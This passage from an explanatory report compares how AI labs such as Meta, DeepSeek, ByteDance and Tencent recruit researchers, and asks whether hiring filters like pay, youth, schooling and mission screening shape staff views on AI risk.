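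The better-known losses came a year later. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 people in the memo, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). The article mentioned only one other departed star, Pang, so much of the original group may still have been there. Tulloch's exit became public the following month. He had waited until Meta launched its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it.

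Meta still hires this way. Luke Metz joined in August, after leaving OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab in 2024 and returning to OpenAI earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta also hired three people from OpenAI's computing team in April. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them had quit by July because of problems with the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

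But most of the people who now work on Meta's models were not star recruits. Kan and colleagues report that in May 2026, as part of a round of layoffs and restructuring, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to make training tasks for its models full time. They included 70% of the company's new graduates. Even if Zuckerberg had filled all 50 places on his original team, these engineers would outnumber the star recruits by sixty to one. A poll of everyone involved would therefore mostly measure what ordinary Meta engineers believe, but the star recruits have more influence over what to build and how carefully to test it, because they set the research agenda.

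### Missionaries and mercenaries

After losing several researchers to Meta, Altman told those who remained that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He meant that people who believe in a lab's purpose will do better work than people who came for the money. He also predicted that Meta's methods would cause deep cultural problems.

Altman's description of OpenAI's staff as missionaries was a recruiting argument, and he added a financial one. In the same message, he told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's, according to TheFly, and hinted that the company was reviewing pay across its research organisation, according to Futurism's *Leaky Ship*. OpenAI later paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock vest sooner.

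Altman's best evidence is the number of researchers who turned Meta down. The New York Times reported that Meta had approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June 2025, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted ten who had moved shortly afterwards. Even if all ten were among the 45, fewer than a quarter had left. Devotion to OpenAI's mission could explain this, but so could OpenAI's counter-offers, hope that its shares would rise sharply, or doubts about Meta. The Wall Street Journal found that some recruits hesitated because of Meta's poor record in generative AI. Some of the 45 may also never have received a formal offer.

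The departures from Meta fit poorly with Altman's theory, because a mercenary should stay until the money has arrived. Yu left after about 14 months and Tulloch after less than a year, although Meta had reportedly offered Tulloch a deal lasting at least six years. Both probably gave up shares, unless someone compensated them. Yu said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but didn't say what it was. His reason sounds like a missionary's, but a corporate trainer, Edgar Perez, had told Paoli a year earlier that people with that much money might stay for a year or two and then start companies.

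Tulloch's career shows how little the two labels explain. He refused a very large offer from Meta, which looks like conviction, but later accepted an offer from the company. If he has now moved to Anthropic, he has joined the lab best known for branding itself on safety, which TNW says also pays the highest salaries in the industry.

### Whose views did Meta import?

Very large pay offers sort researchers less by their attachment to a lab's mission than modest offers do. This makes them less likely to draw mainly people who care less about the mission, and so perhaps less about risk. If ten researchers value their lab's mission to different degrees, the least attached might leave for an extra $10 million, the next for $20 million, and so on up to $100 million. A rival that offers an extra $30 million gets the three least attached, who would leave for $20 million on average. A rival that offers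 an extra $80 million gets eight of the ten, who would leave for $45 million on average, not far below the whole group's average of $55 million.

As with Anthropic's stock question, willingness to give up money also reveals little about how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

The opposite prediction is that the recruits brought their former employers' views to Meta. Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, so Meta would have acquired mostly OpenAI's mix of opinions, whatever that is. The memo lists only one recruit from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, who had worked on running trained models efficiently and had previously spent 11 years at Meta. He may have brought Anthropic's outlook with him, or he may simply have been returning to a former employer.

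The recruits' earlier work isn't enough to establish how they view risk. In his memo, Zuckerberg credits them with models and products rather than safety research, but he wrote it to show off what they could build. People who train large models often also help make them refuse dangerous requests.

Frequent moves between labs give some support to the import prediction. Metz and Tulloch have both worked for OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Meta, and xAI has hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. If labs keep hiring one another's senior people, the views of senior staff can't differ much from lab to lab unless people change their views when they change jobs.

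Meta did hire some people for their work on safety. According to Kan and colleagues, one purpose of the Scale deal was to recruit the best members of Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs, a group named for testing models and making them behave as intended. Gross also came from a company named for safety, Safe Superintelligence, but Meta put him in charge of AI products.

The clearest case is Virtue AI, a safety and security start-up that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. Meta hired its staff in June 2026, including the co-founder Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and safety specialist, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). By early October, about three months later, Meta was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Stone blamed clashing work styles and said Meta's superintelligence group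 was still focused on safety. A clash of styles could mean that the newcomers wanted more caution than Meta did, or only that professors and product teams have different working habits.

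## How DeepSeek chooses young researchers trained in China

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thinks a record of building successful models matters little in a long project, whereas Meta paid most for people who had one. He explained why in a May 2023 interview with Lily Yu for the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. At the time, Liang was also running High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and had just set up DeepSeek as a separate company.

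### Why Liang prefers beginners

Liang agreed that a company with a short-term goal should hire people who have done the job before. In the long run, he said, basic skills, creativity and passion matter more. An experienced person will tell you straight away how to do something, while a beginner will try different approaches and look for one that suits the situation. DeepSeek therefore filled most of its core technical jobs with new graduates and people one or two years out of university.

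The argument is strongest where knowledge goes out of date quickly. If researchers train models differently every year, someone with ten years' experience has spent most of that time on methods now obsolete. Experience is more useful in work that changes slowly, such as keeping servers running for millions of users, and DeepSeek has recently begun to look for experienced people to do such work.

Liang's own evidence came from finance. High-Flyer's core team, including Liang, had started with no experience of quantitative investing. One of its two best salespeople used to export German machinery, and the other had written code for a securities firm. These examples show that beginners can succeed, but not how often they do, because reporters rarely interview the founders of funds that failed with inexperienced staff. Liang also admitted that the sales team achieved nothing in its first year,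 so a firm that hires this way needs patience and spare cash.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to choose these researchers to save money. An insider told 36Kr that its salaries match, and often exceed, those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a translation by KrASIA.

Liang has also relied less than some Chinese rivals on *returnees*, Chinese researchers who went back to China after studying or working abroad. He told Yu in another interview in July 2024 that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model included no returnees. Its members were *domestically trained researchers*, whose whole education and career have been in China. Most were new graduates of top universities, PhD students in their fourth or fifth year, or people who had graduated a few years earlier.

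Liang was describing one team, and he didn't say he turned returnees away. He conceded that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

Liang may have gone further in May 2026, at a four-hour meeting with investors. According to a transcript that circulated online in July, he said that chance largely decides which Chinese researchers go abroad, and that the cleverest don't all leave. He would have had good reason to tell investors this, because he was asking them to back a team that had mostly stayed. The copy of the transcript on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it either, according to a story carried by Fortune (2026). The same story reported that Liang paused a new funding round partly out of frustration at online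 reports of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

### How teams form without assigned roles

Liang told Yu in 2024 that DeepSeek generally doesn't define jobs in advance. People arrive with their own ideas, discuss problems with whoever is interested, and divide the work among themselves. Anyone can use the company's chips without approval. But once an idea looks promising, managers assign people and computing power to it.

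The best-known product of this system is multi-head latent attention, or MLA. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier words to predict the next one. In the standard design, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier word: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the word is, and a value, which carries the word's content. Each of the model's many attention "heads", which pick up different kinds of connection, has its own pair for every word, so a long text takes up a lot of memory. With MLA, the model stores one short, compressed list per word and computes the keys and values from it as needed.

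According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the 2024 interview, MLA needs only 5 to 13% of the memory that the usual design does. A batch of conversations that used to fill 100 gigabytes would now fill 5 to 13, so the same chips could serve many more people.

MLA began when one young researcher reviewed the main ways attention had changed over the years and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. The researcher could not have finished it without the staff and chips that management provided. One engineer told 36Kr that other companies might copy MLA but would never have questioned the standard design.

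This is a single success that the company likes to talk about. It is unclear how many other ideas failed, or whether an experienced researcher with the same freedom would have done as well. In the leaked transcript, Liang compares this kind of research to drawing lots for a prize. He says that anyone can draw, and that he doesn't know whether talent decides who wins. If he is right, the number of people free to try may matter more than their age.

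The researchers' freedom to choose their work has limits. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports, from the leaked minutes, that managers try to keep assigned tasks to half of working time and leave the rest to the researchers. But Liang also reportedly told the investors that half the core researchers were labelling data, which few curious graduates would hope to do.

In principle, a DeepSeek researcher who worried about AI's dangers could study them in the free half of the week without first persuading a manager. An xAI engineer who has to justify chips to Musk every week would find that harder.

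### How hiring changed in 2026

DeepSeek took its first outside funding in June 2026. It raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including around 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to the South China Morning Post. On 25 June DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reported that the company advertised 33 kinds of job, promised newcomers the most important tasks, and said it had "never sought geniuses".

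All 33 were open to interns. Cui Tianyi, who had joined in March, even invited outstanding students who had just taken China's university entrance exam to apply for internships, according to *梁文锋不需要天才* (闫, 2026). Cui runs the Harness team, which builds the software that lets a model work as an agent.

Other requirements became stricter. 钛媒体's *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* quotes a headhunter who said that a strong CV had been enough in 2025, but that many posts now required deep knowledge of one specialism. DeepSeek had split its research job into at least four separate jobs. For the Harness team, Cui set no minimum or maximum years of experience for engineers, but required researchers to have at least two years of research experience and a paper at a leading conference.

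The bigger change came in September, when DeepSeek advertised about 150 more posts. All were in engineering and none in research, according to Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026) reports Cui's explanation that data, training jobs and users were all growing fast, and that DeepSeek needed engineers to maintain and rewrite systems that might not cope.

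| When | Posts | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Core technical jobs, according to Liang | Mostly none to two years |
| Around the release of the V3 model | Technical staff, according to a headhunter quoted by KrASIA | Up to three to five years; over eight often meant rejection |
| Summer 2026 | Harness engineers | No fixed number of years |
| Summer 2026 | Harness researchers | At least two years of research |
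| September 2026 | About 150 engineers | Two to ten years |

DeepSeek's preference for fresh graduates has therefore weakened, especially in engineering, where the September advert excluded them. It may well persist in the research teams. The 2026 adverts don't show whom DeepSeek hired, and a company can hire people with less experience than it advertised for.

The new engineers could quickly change the company's make-up. Tao reported that DeepSeek had about 150 people in early 2025 and more than 300 by the time it released its V4 model in 2026. If it had 300 staff, filled all 150 posts and lost nobody, the September recruits would be a third of the company. The share would be smaller if the June drive had already brought in many people.

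DeepSeek may also lose some of its informality as it grows. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that some departments need a proper hierarchy, that work was stalling without one, and that he had already begun making changes. A graduate who joins such a department will have a boss, and may find it harder to pursue an odd idea or to disagree.

钛媒体 singled out one job from the June hiring drive, for "cross-disciplinary" talent. Applicants could come from any academic subject but had to meet four requirements: a lasting enthusiasm for AI that they had acted on, practical skill and independent thinking, basic programming, and a good educational background. DeepSeek also favoured people who had taken an unusual path or founded a company. The job resembles xAI's search for exceptional work, and the advert's call for people of extraordinary ability seems inconsistent with the claim that DeepSeek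 never sought geniuses.

DeepSeek had already hired people from outside computing, including a self-taught physicist and an operations engineer who had been a complete novice, according to KrASIA. Burleigh (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek’s CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* that Liang also put people with a literary background on engineering teams to help refine the models.

### Li Bojie's application

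Li Bojie, a 34-year-old engineer, publicly described how DeepSeek assessed him in summer 2026. The published accounts don't include the interviewer's side. Li had earned a doctorate in a joint programme of the University of Science and Technology of China and Microsoft Research Asia, and had been in the first intake of Huawei's "genius youth" scheme. He was then chief scientist at Pine AI, a start-up that makes a voice assistant. He had elite Chinese training but was well past the age of a typical DeepSeek recruit.

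A headhunter sent Li's CV to DeepSeek on 12 June for an engineering job on the Harness team. Li took a written test on 20 June and passed. He already had offers from other companies and pressed DeepSeek to hurry, but he didn't get a first interview until early July.

In that interview, he had to design, in as much detail as possible, a system in which several AI agents work together. The interviewer wanted to know what components it would have, how the agents would communicate, and how the system would manage context, the information available to each agent while it works.

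The second interview, held online, went badly. Li guessed that the interviewer was born around 1998 or 2000. The interviewer asked about engineering challenges in Li's past work, and Li talked about getting agents to finish long tasks and make fewer things up. The interviewer considered these research problems and kept asking for engineering ones. Li told 闫 that the interviewer said such matters were none of his concern, which Li found insulting.

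A coding exercise followed. Li had two screens, one showing the video call and the other the shared code editor. The interviewer said that Li kept glancing at the left-hand screen, accused him of copying code, and refused to go on unless Li could prove otherwise. Li ended the interview and complained about it on social media.

Li says he withdrew, though press reports often describe him as a rejected candidate. DeepSeek might have turned him down anyway. He told 闫 that he would have preferred a research job, and an interviewer filling an engineering post had a legitimate reason to ask about engineering. The accusation of cheating is harder to assess, because someone with a video call on one screen and an editor on another will look from side to side whether or not he is copying.

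In *The Bojie Li–DeepSeek Interview Controversy*, the software developer Vonng wrote that Li's account was probably accurate. Vonng's charitable explanation was that DeepSeek had recruited almost entirely on campuses, had only just begun to hire experienced people, and handled it clumsily. A former investor in one of Li's companies later accused Li of breaking an agreement. Li disputed this, and the quarrel has no bearing on what happened in the interview.

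DeepSeek seems to have tested Li much as it tests new graduates. Some of them told 钛媒体 that they had gone through more than six rounds, with live coding and system design. They said interviewers questioned them about their papers until they ran out of answers, to check that they had really done the work. Another candidate, who interviewed in Beijing in January 2024, described on Glassdoor a written test on probability, machine learning and coding, followed by a technical interview and a research interview. By contrast, Li said that other Chinese labs gave him no coding rounds, and that some of their most senior people talked to him about his research.

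Li's guess about his interviewer's age suggests that people in their twenties may often conduct these interviews. If so, recent recruits help choose the next ones, much as technical staff do at xAI.

### Medals and limits on experience

People who had worked with DeepSeek told 36Kr that the company gives heavy weight to competition results and usually rejects candidates whose best result is below a gold medal. One employee's CV listed three gold medals from the ICPC, the main university programming contest. Li believed DeepSeek wanted very clever young people with gold medals from national or international contests.

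But Li had only a bronze from China's national informatics olympiad, and he still reached a second interview. He was also seven years past his doctorate, beyond the three to five years that a headhunter described as the limit. Neither rule can be absolute, unless DeepSeek had already relaxed both by the time he applied.

Recruiters give similar explanations for DeepSeek's suspicion of experience. Xiao Mafeng, who runs the recruitment platform TTC, told 闫 that the company isn't dazzled by anyone's CV, dislikes bringing in executives from big internet companies, and promises nobody a management job. A headhunter quoted by KrASIA said that famous veterans carry the baggage of past success and fear failure. These recruiters deal with DeepSeek regularly, but they know more about which candidates it rejects than about its reasons. A veteran may turn down a salary that is too low or fail a hard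 coding test, and a recruiter can more tactfully blame the company's preference for young people.

One candidate who reached a third interview told 闫 that DeepSeek had found nothing wrong with him but wanted the best. An AI entrepreneur attributed the high bar to DeepSeek's wish to keep out people who would use its name to raise money for their own start-ups. If so, part of its screening would be similar to Anthropic's question about worthless stock, since both companies would be looking for people who care about more than money.

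### What DeepSeek asks about beliefs

In 2023 Liang told Yu that DeepSeek ensures "value alignment when hiring", which is mission screening in a loose sense. The values he mentioned were passion, curiosity, humility and wanting to do research more than to make money. None of the candidates reported being asked whether AI is dangerous. The closest was the research interview described on Glassdoor, which covered "general views" and perhaps some questions about behaviour.

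In 2024, ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's mission statement was only about unravelling the mystery of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with curiosity, and did not mention safety, competition or stakes for humanity. In its 2026 recruitment advert, DeepSeek did mention the stakes, but as an attraction. It told candidates that humanity was on the eve of AGI and that they would have a front-row seat.

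Someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI would probably not apply to DeepSeek, but someone who thinks it dangerous but fascinating might apply gladly, and nothing in the known hiring process would reveal that worry. In Anthropic's culture interview, by contrast, even a candidate who has never thought about safety has to say something about it.

One of the four research specialisms is alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. 钛媒体 says alignment covers both safety and usefulness, but that specialists are in demand mainly to design better rewards for training models to reason. An engineer could design those rewards well without worrying about a catastrophe.

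If the leaked transcript is accurate, staff do seem to share one belief, that AI should be cheap and open. Liang told the investors that many employees cheered in the company's group chat when DeepSeek cut a model's price by three quarters, and he presented cheap, open AI as the purpose that holds the company together. People who feel strongly that everyone should have powerful AI may be unreceptive to the idea that some models are too dangerous to release. But Liang also said that nobody had ever written the vision down and that employees probably each understood it differently. In 2024 he had told Yu that staff did not even agree on the route to AGI.

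An unwritten culture gives the founder a lot of influence. Liang told Yu that leaders' decisions become unspoken rules for everyone else. A recruit who arrives with no firm view of AI risk may therefore pick one up from Liang.

### Youth, schooling, training in China and curiosity

DeepSeek's typical recruit is young and curious, went to an elite university and trained in China. These traits often occur together, but each could affect views of risk differently.

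Young recruits, especially new graduates, bring few opinions from previous employers, whereas Meta's star recruits may have brought OpenAI's outlook with them. This could make DeepSeek's staff more alike in their views after a few years, without making them more or less worried about risk on average. Young staff may also be slower to contradict a famous founder, although they have smaller mortgages and can more easily afford to quit.

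**Elite schooling** narrows the range of people a recruit has studied with. If most recruits come from a few universities, whatever students discuss there will be over-represented at the lab. A gold medal in programming, by contrast, shows speed and skill on problems with known answers, and has no obvious link to optimism or pessimism about AI.

**Training in China** determines which courses, supervisors and arguments a researcher encounters. Liang says chance largely decides who goes abroad, but he was talking about intelligence, not opinions. If opinions don't affect who leaves either, those who leave and those who stay would start out with much the same views, and any later difference would come from what they learned in each place. However, students who already worry about AI may be more eager to go where more people study the problem.

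Curiosity may draw a researcher strongly to the question of how to control an advanced AI, or it may make them resent any rule that delays the next experiment.

An outsider could easily attribute the effect of one of these filters to another. In the invented pool below, researchers trained in China are less likely to worry about AI than those trained abroad, and age makes no difference.

| Invented group | People | Worried about AI | Share |
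|---|---|---|---|
| Young, trained in China | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Young, trained abroad | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Older, trained in China | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Older, trained abroad | 150 | 45 | 30% |

A lab that hired all the young people and nobody else would have 30 worried staff out of 200, or 15%, compared with 25% at a lab that hired only the older ones. The gap would exist because more of the young people had trained in China, but it would look as though youth made people relaxed about AI. A lab that hired only people trained in China would have 10%, whatever their ages.

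In this example, DeepSeek's shift towards experienced engineers would raise the share of worried staff only if it brought in people who had trained abroad. Cui's Harness team could hire such people, since it accepts any nationality and asks only that recruits can work in Chinese.

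## Hiring at other Chinese labs and at labs in other countries

Chinese labs other than DeepSeek also ask for little experience. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied adverts from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The minimum experience requested for technical posts averaged 1.6 years at these companies, compared with 5.5 years at American labs.

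Part of the gap comes from the way Wu and colleagues counted. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering posts were for students and new graduates, which they treated as requiring no experience. Among adverts that specified years of experience, the Chinese average was 3.4 and the American average was still 5.5. They also point out that the Chinese government presses universities to make campus recruitment the main route into work, while an American employer that hired this way might break the law. A Chinese lab can therefore have young staff without sharing Liang's theory about beginners.

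Job adverts also leave out the people a company approaches directly. At ByteDance and Tencent, some of those people run the teams that the graduates join.

### Graduates and senior recruits at ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, has about 1,000 people, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. The full-time posts in Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* were for new PhDs. For the class of 2027, the company merged that scheme into a larger one that also takes people with bachelor's and master's degrees. In *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment*, Seed promises to put potential ahead of experience and tells applicants to expect three to five technical interviews and one with human resources.

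In July 2026 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, opened its Qingyun programme to people graduating between January 2026 and December 2027. It set no upper limit on pay, according to 快科技's *全球抢顶尖AI人才！腾讯青云计划2027校招启动 薪资无上限* (2026). Outstanding interns can earn as much as permanent staff, and newcomers can take their ideas straight to senior technical managers.

Pay with no upper limit isn't necessarily high. 快科技 reports that the best PhDs can earn a million yuan or more a year (about $150,000). The recruiter Xiao Mafeng quoted 闫 3 million yuan for a new PhD working on large models. Even that is less than a hundredth of what Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke per year.

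Both companies have hired from American labs for their top jobs. Wu Yonghui, who took over Seed's model research in early 2025, had spent nearly 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models. Tencent put Vinces Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of its language models in December 2025. Zheng (2026) reported in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* that Tencent then hired Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI. By September, Tian was head of Tencent's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

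Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, recruited in person, much as Zuckerberg did. From late 2023 he often met AI researchers, including some who hadn't finished their doctorates. ByteDance also hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek. Unnamed sources cited in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) said Guo's pay package could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options.

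A graduate who has never left China can therefore join Tencent and work for someone who learned the job at OpenAI. If managers pass on their opinions, a few senior appointments could affect a lab's views more than hundreds of graduate interviews. But the reports of these appointments don't mention what Wu, Yao or Tian thinks about the dangers of AI.

Junior staff can sometimes influence their managers too. Zeng Yan joined ByteDance as a new graduate in 2021, after a master's degree in Montreal, and became one of the leaders of its Seedance video model. In late 2025 she wanted to train a version with at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer because a larger model might be an expensive failure. 雷峰网, citing 36Kr, reports that Wu and another senior manager backed her at the formal review. ByteDance evidently lets a young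 employee argue for a more ambitious model, but she might have received less support if she had argued for delay.

### Faith in AI and commitment to safety

ByteDance lists "strong faith in technology and visionary goals" as the first quality it wants in graduate recruits. The Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) told the class of 2026 that it wanted firm believers in AGI. In one robotics job advert, Alibaba counted a passion for AGI in an applicant's favour. So some Chinese labs do ask for belief, though mainly in what the technology can achieve.

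Rejecting applicants who think AGI is impossible does not necessarily make a lab's staff complacent. Such people have little reason to fear AGI, so turning them away may raise the share of staff who worry about it, as well as the share who are eager for it to arrive.

ByteDance's hiring for one small team is closer to Anthropic's mission screening. In October 2026 it announced a worldwide search for ten researchers to join a new Alignment & Preparedness department, with jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The department will write rules for how models should behave, look for safer training methods and prepare for unknown risks, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). ByteDance's advert for a US post, with base pay of $254,400 to $588,000, lists "a genuine commitment to advancing safety alongside capabilities" as a minimum qualification.

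The wording would suit someone who wants to make powerful models safer, but not someone who wants ByteDance to stop building them. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) notes that scrutiny of AI agents was growing in China and the United States at the time, so outside pressure may explain the new team just as well as a change in the company's views would.

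Ten new hires would barely change the mix of views at Seed. If 100 of its 1,000 staff were worried about AI and all ten new hires were too, the worried share would rise from 10% to 10.9%. The new team could still matter a great deal if managers let it delay a release.

### Founders and recruits at the smaller labs

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta. Apple wanted to hire him, but he returned to China. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Jiang Daxin, the founder of StepFun, also has an American doctorate and worked for Microsoft in China.

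MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo are model teams inside large companies, so neither has a founder in the same sense. Luo Fuli, who runs MiMo, used to work at DeepSeek.

A lab with a domestic founder may still hire people who studied abroad. 凤凰网 reported that a researcher who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined Zhipu after returning to China, and said on a podcast that he had come back for his wife. His reason and Yang's have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. If that is typical, we can't tell whether researchers worry about AI just from their decision to return, but two anecdotes can't show what is typical.

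The smaller labs also want different skills. Wu and colleagues found that most of Zhipu's commercial posts were for selling to businesses, and that the intended customers included government bodies and state-owned companies. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted marketers. MiniMax, which earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, had 16 vacancies in San Francisco and others in cities such as London, Singapore and Berlin. Its staff may therefore encounter a wider range of opinion than DeepSeek's.

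### Do the leading teams form a closed circle?

Li Bojie, the engineer who fell out with DeepSeek, told 闫 that the core people in large models worked at companies such as Moonshot, StepFun, DeepSeek and ByteDance. He thought they had formed a circle that outsiders found hard to enter.

Li's own experience that summer is evidence against this. Although he had spent three years working on applications rather than models, Yan, Luo and StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, all interviewed him, and he got several offers. But with his elite training he wasn't an ordinary outsider, and Zhang had read one of his papers.

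A shortage of jobs could also make the field look closed. A Tsinghua postgraduate told 闫 that nearly everyone in a 12-person laboratory had gone to ByteDance or another large company, mostly for non-research jobs. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thought only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. With so few employers, specialists will keep working with the same people even if nobody is trying to exclude others.

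Technical specialists move between labs. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 left Seed in about a year, and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent.

Movement like this tends to even out differences in outlook, but slowly. Take two invented labs of equal size, one with 40% of its staff worried about AI and the other with 10%. If they swap a randomly chosen share *m* of their staff each year, and nobody changes their mind, then after *n* years

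gap between the labs = 30 × (1 − 2*m*)ⁿ percentage points.

If the labs swap a tenth of their staff with each other each year, the gap between them halves in about three years. If they swap 3%, roughly the share of Seed that went to Tencent, it halves in about 11 years. Senior hires would speed this up if their new colleagues adopted their views.

The calculation fails if people choose employers who agree with them. ByteDance's ten safety jobs could attract worried researchers from rivals, which would leave the rivals' staff a little less worried on average and widen the gap.

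If AI lab staff form a closed social circle, the American one may be tighter than the Chinese one. Wu and colleagues report that about 85% of vacancies at leading American labs were in San Francisco. The Chinese vacancies were mostly spread across Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, so fewer people from rival labs there are likely to share a house or meet at parties.

### Labs outside China and the United States

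Chinese labs attract very few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Language is one obstacle. DeepSeek's Harness team, for example, requires knowledge of Chinese. ByteDance can partly avoid this obstacle by hiring abroad. For its 2027 graduate programme, ByteDance Seed (2026) offered posts in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle as well as in China.

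Some labs elsewhere have relied from the start on expertise gained at foreign companies. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. All three had worked for those companies in Paris, so they didn't have to leave France to learn how an American-owned lab operates.

Sakana AI in Tokyo began the same year with a similar mix. Two of its founders, David Ha and Llion Jones, had been researchers at Google, and the third, Ren Ito, had been a Japanese diplomat. Jones, who is Welsh, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

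The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi teaches students and also develops large models. It recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon, and in 2025 it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it could hire specialists who didn't want to move to the Gulf.

Like Meta's star recruits, these leaders may have brought their former employers' views of risk with them. But they are a poor guide to the rest of the staff, because a lab can hire experts from abroad to run it and local graduates to do most of the work.

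Labs sometimes recruit from these smaller centres too. Sun (2026) reported in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* that Tencent hired Pang Tianyu from Sea AI Lab in Singapore.

In the table below, "none reported" means that no question about mission or risk appears in accounts of the hiring process, though an interviewer may have asked one.

| Lab | Source of recruits | Seniority | Pay | Test used | Question about mission or risk |
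|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Half of technical staff from outside machine learning | Experienced, judging by adverts | Salaries up to $850,000, plus equity | Culture interview; other tests unknown | Yes, on motives and safety trade-offs |
| xAI | Open applications, Musk's other companies, Cursor | Experienced, judging by adverts | Unknown | Statement of exceptional work, technical interviews | Belief in truth-seeking AI required in one advert; safety applicants asked about urgent problems |
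| Meta (star recruits) | OpenAI, Google and other labs | Mostly established | Reportedly up to $300 million over four years; Meta disputes this | Record of past work | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Elite Chinese universities; more experienced engineers since 2026 | Mostly junior; two to ten years for recent engineering posts | Reportedly at or above ByteDance's | Written test, coding, repeated interviews | "Value alignment", but no risk question reported |
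| ByteDance | Universities, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Both | Reportedly up to 100 million yuan a year for one senior recruit | Three to five technical interviews for graduates | Commitment to safety required for a safety post; otherwise unknown |
| Tencent | Universities, OpenAI, ByteDance | Both | No upper limit for graduates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Mostly junior, judging by adverts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
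| Zhipu | At least one returnee; otherwise unknown | Mostly junior, judging by adverts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Unknown | Mostly junior, judging by adverts | Unknown | Unknown | Passion for AGI a bonus in one Alibaba advert |
| MiniMax | China and overseas offices | Mostly junior, judging by adverts | Unknown | Research discussion with the founder, for one senior candidate | None reported |
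| StepFun | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Research discussion with the chief scientist, for one senior candidate | None reported |
| Xiaomi | Its model chief came from DeepSeek; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Research discussion with the model chief, for one senior candidate | None reported |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Universities | New graduates | Unknown | Written test, three or four interviews | Firm belief in AGI wanted |
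| Mistral AI | Founders from Google DeepMind and Meta; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sakana AI | Two founders from Google; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University | President from Carnegie Mellon; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

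## Career data: where staff trained and how long they stay

Researchers have tried to use public records to find out who joins a lab and how long they stay, because job adverts and interviews show only whom the lab wants. For DeepSeek, they mostly use the author lists on its scientific papers. For American labs, they use LinkedIn profiles and other public job histories.

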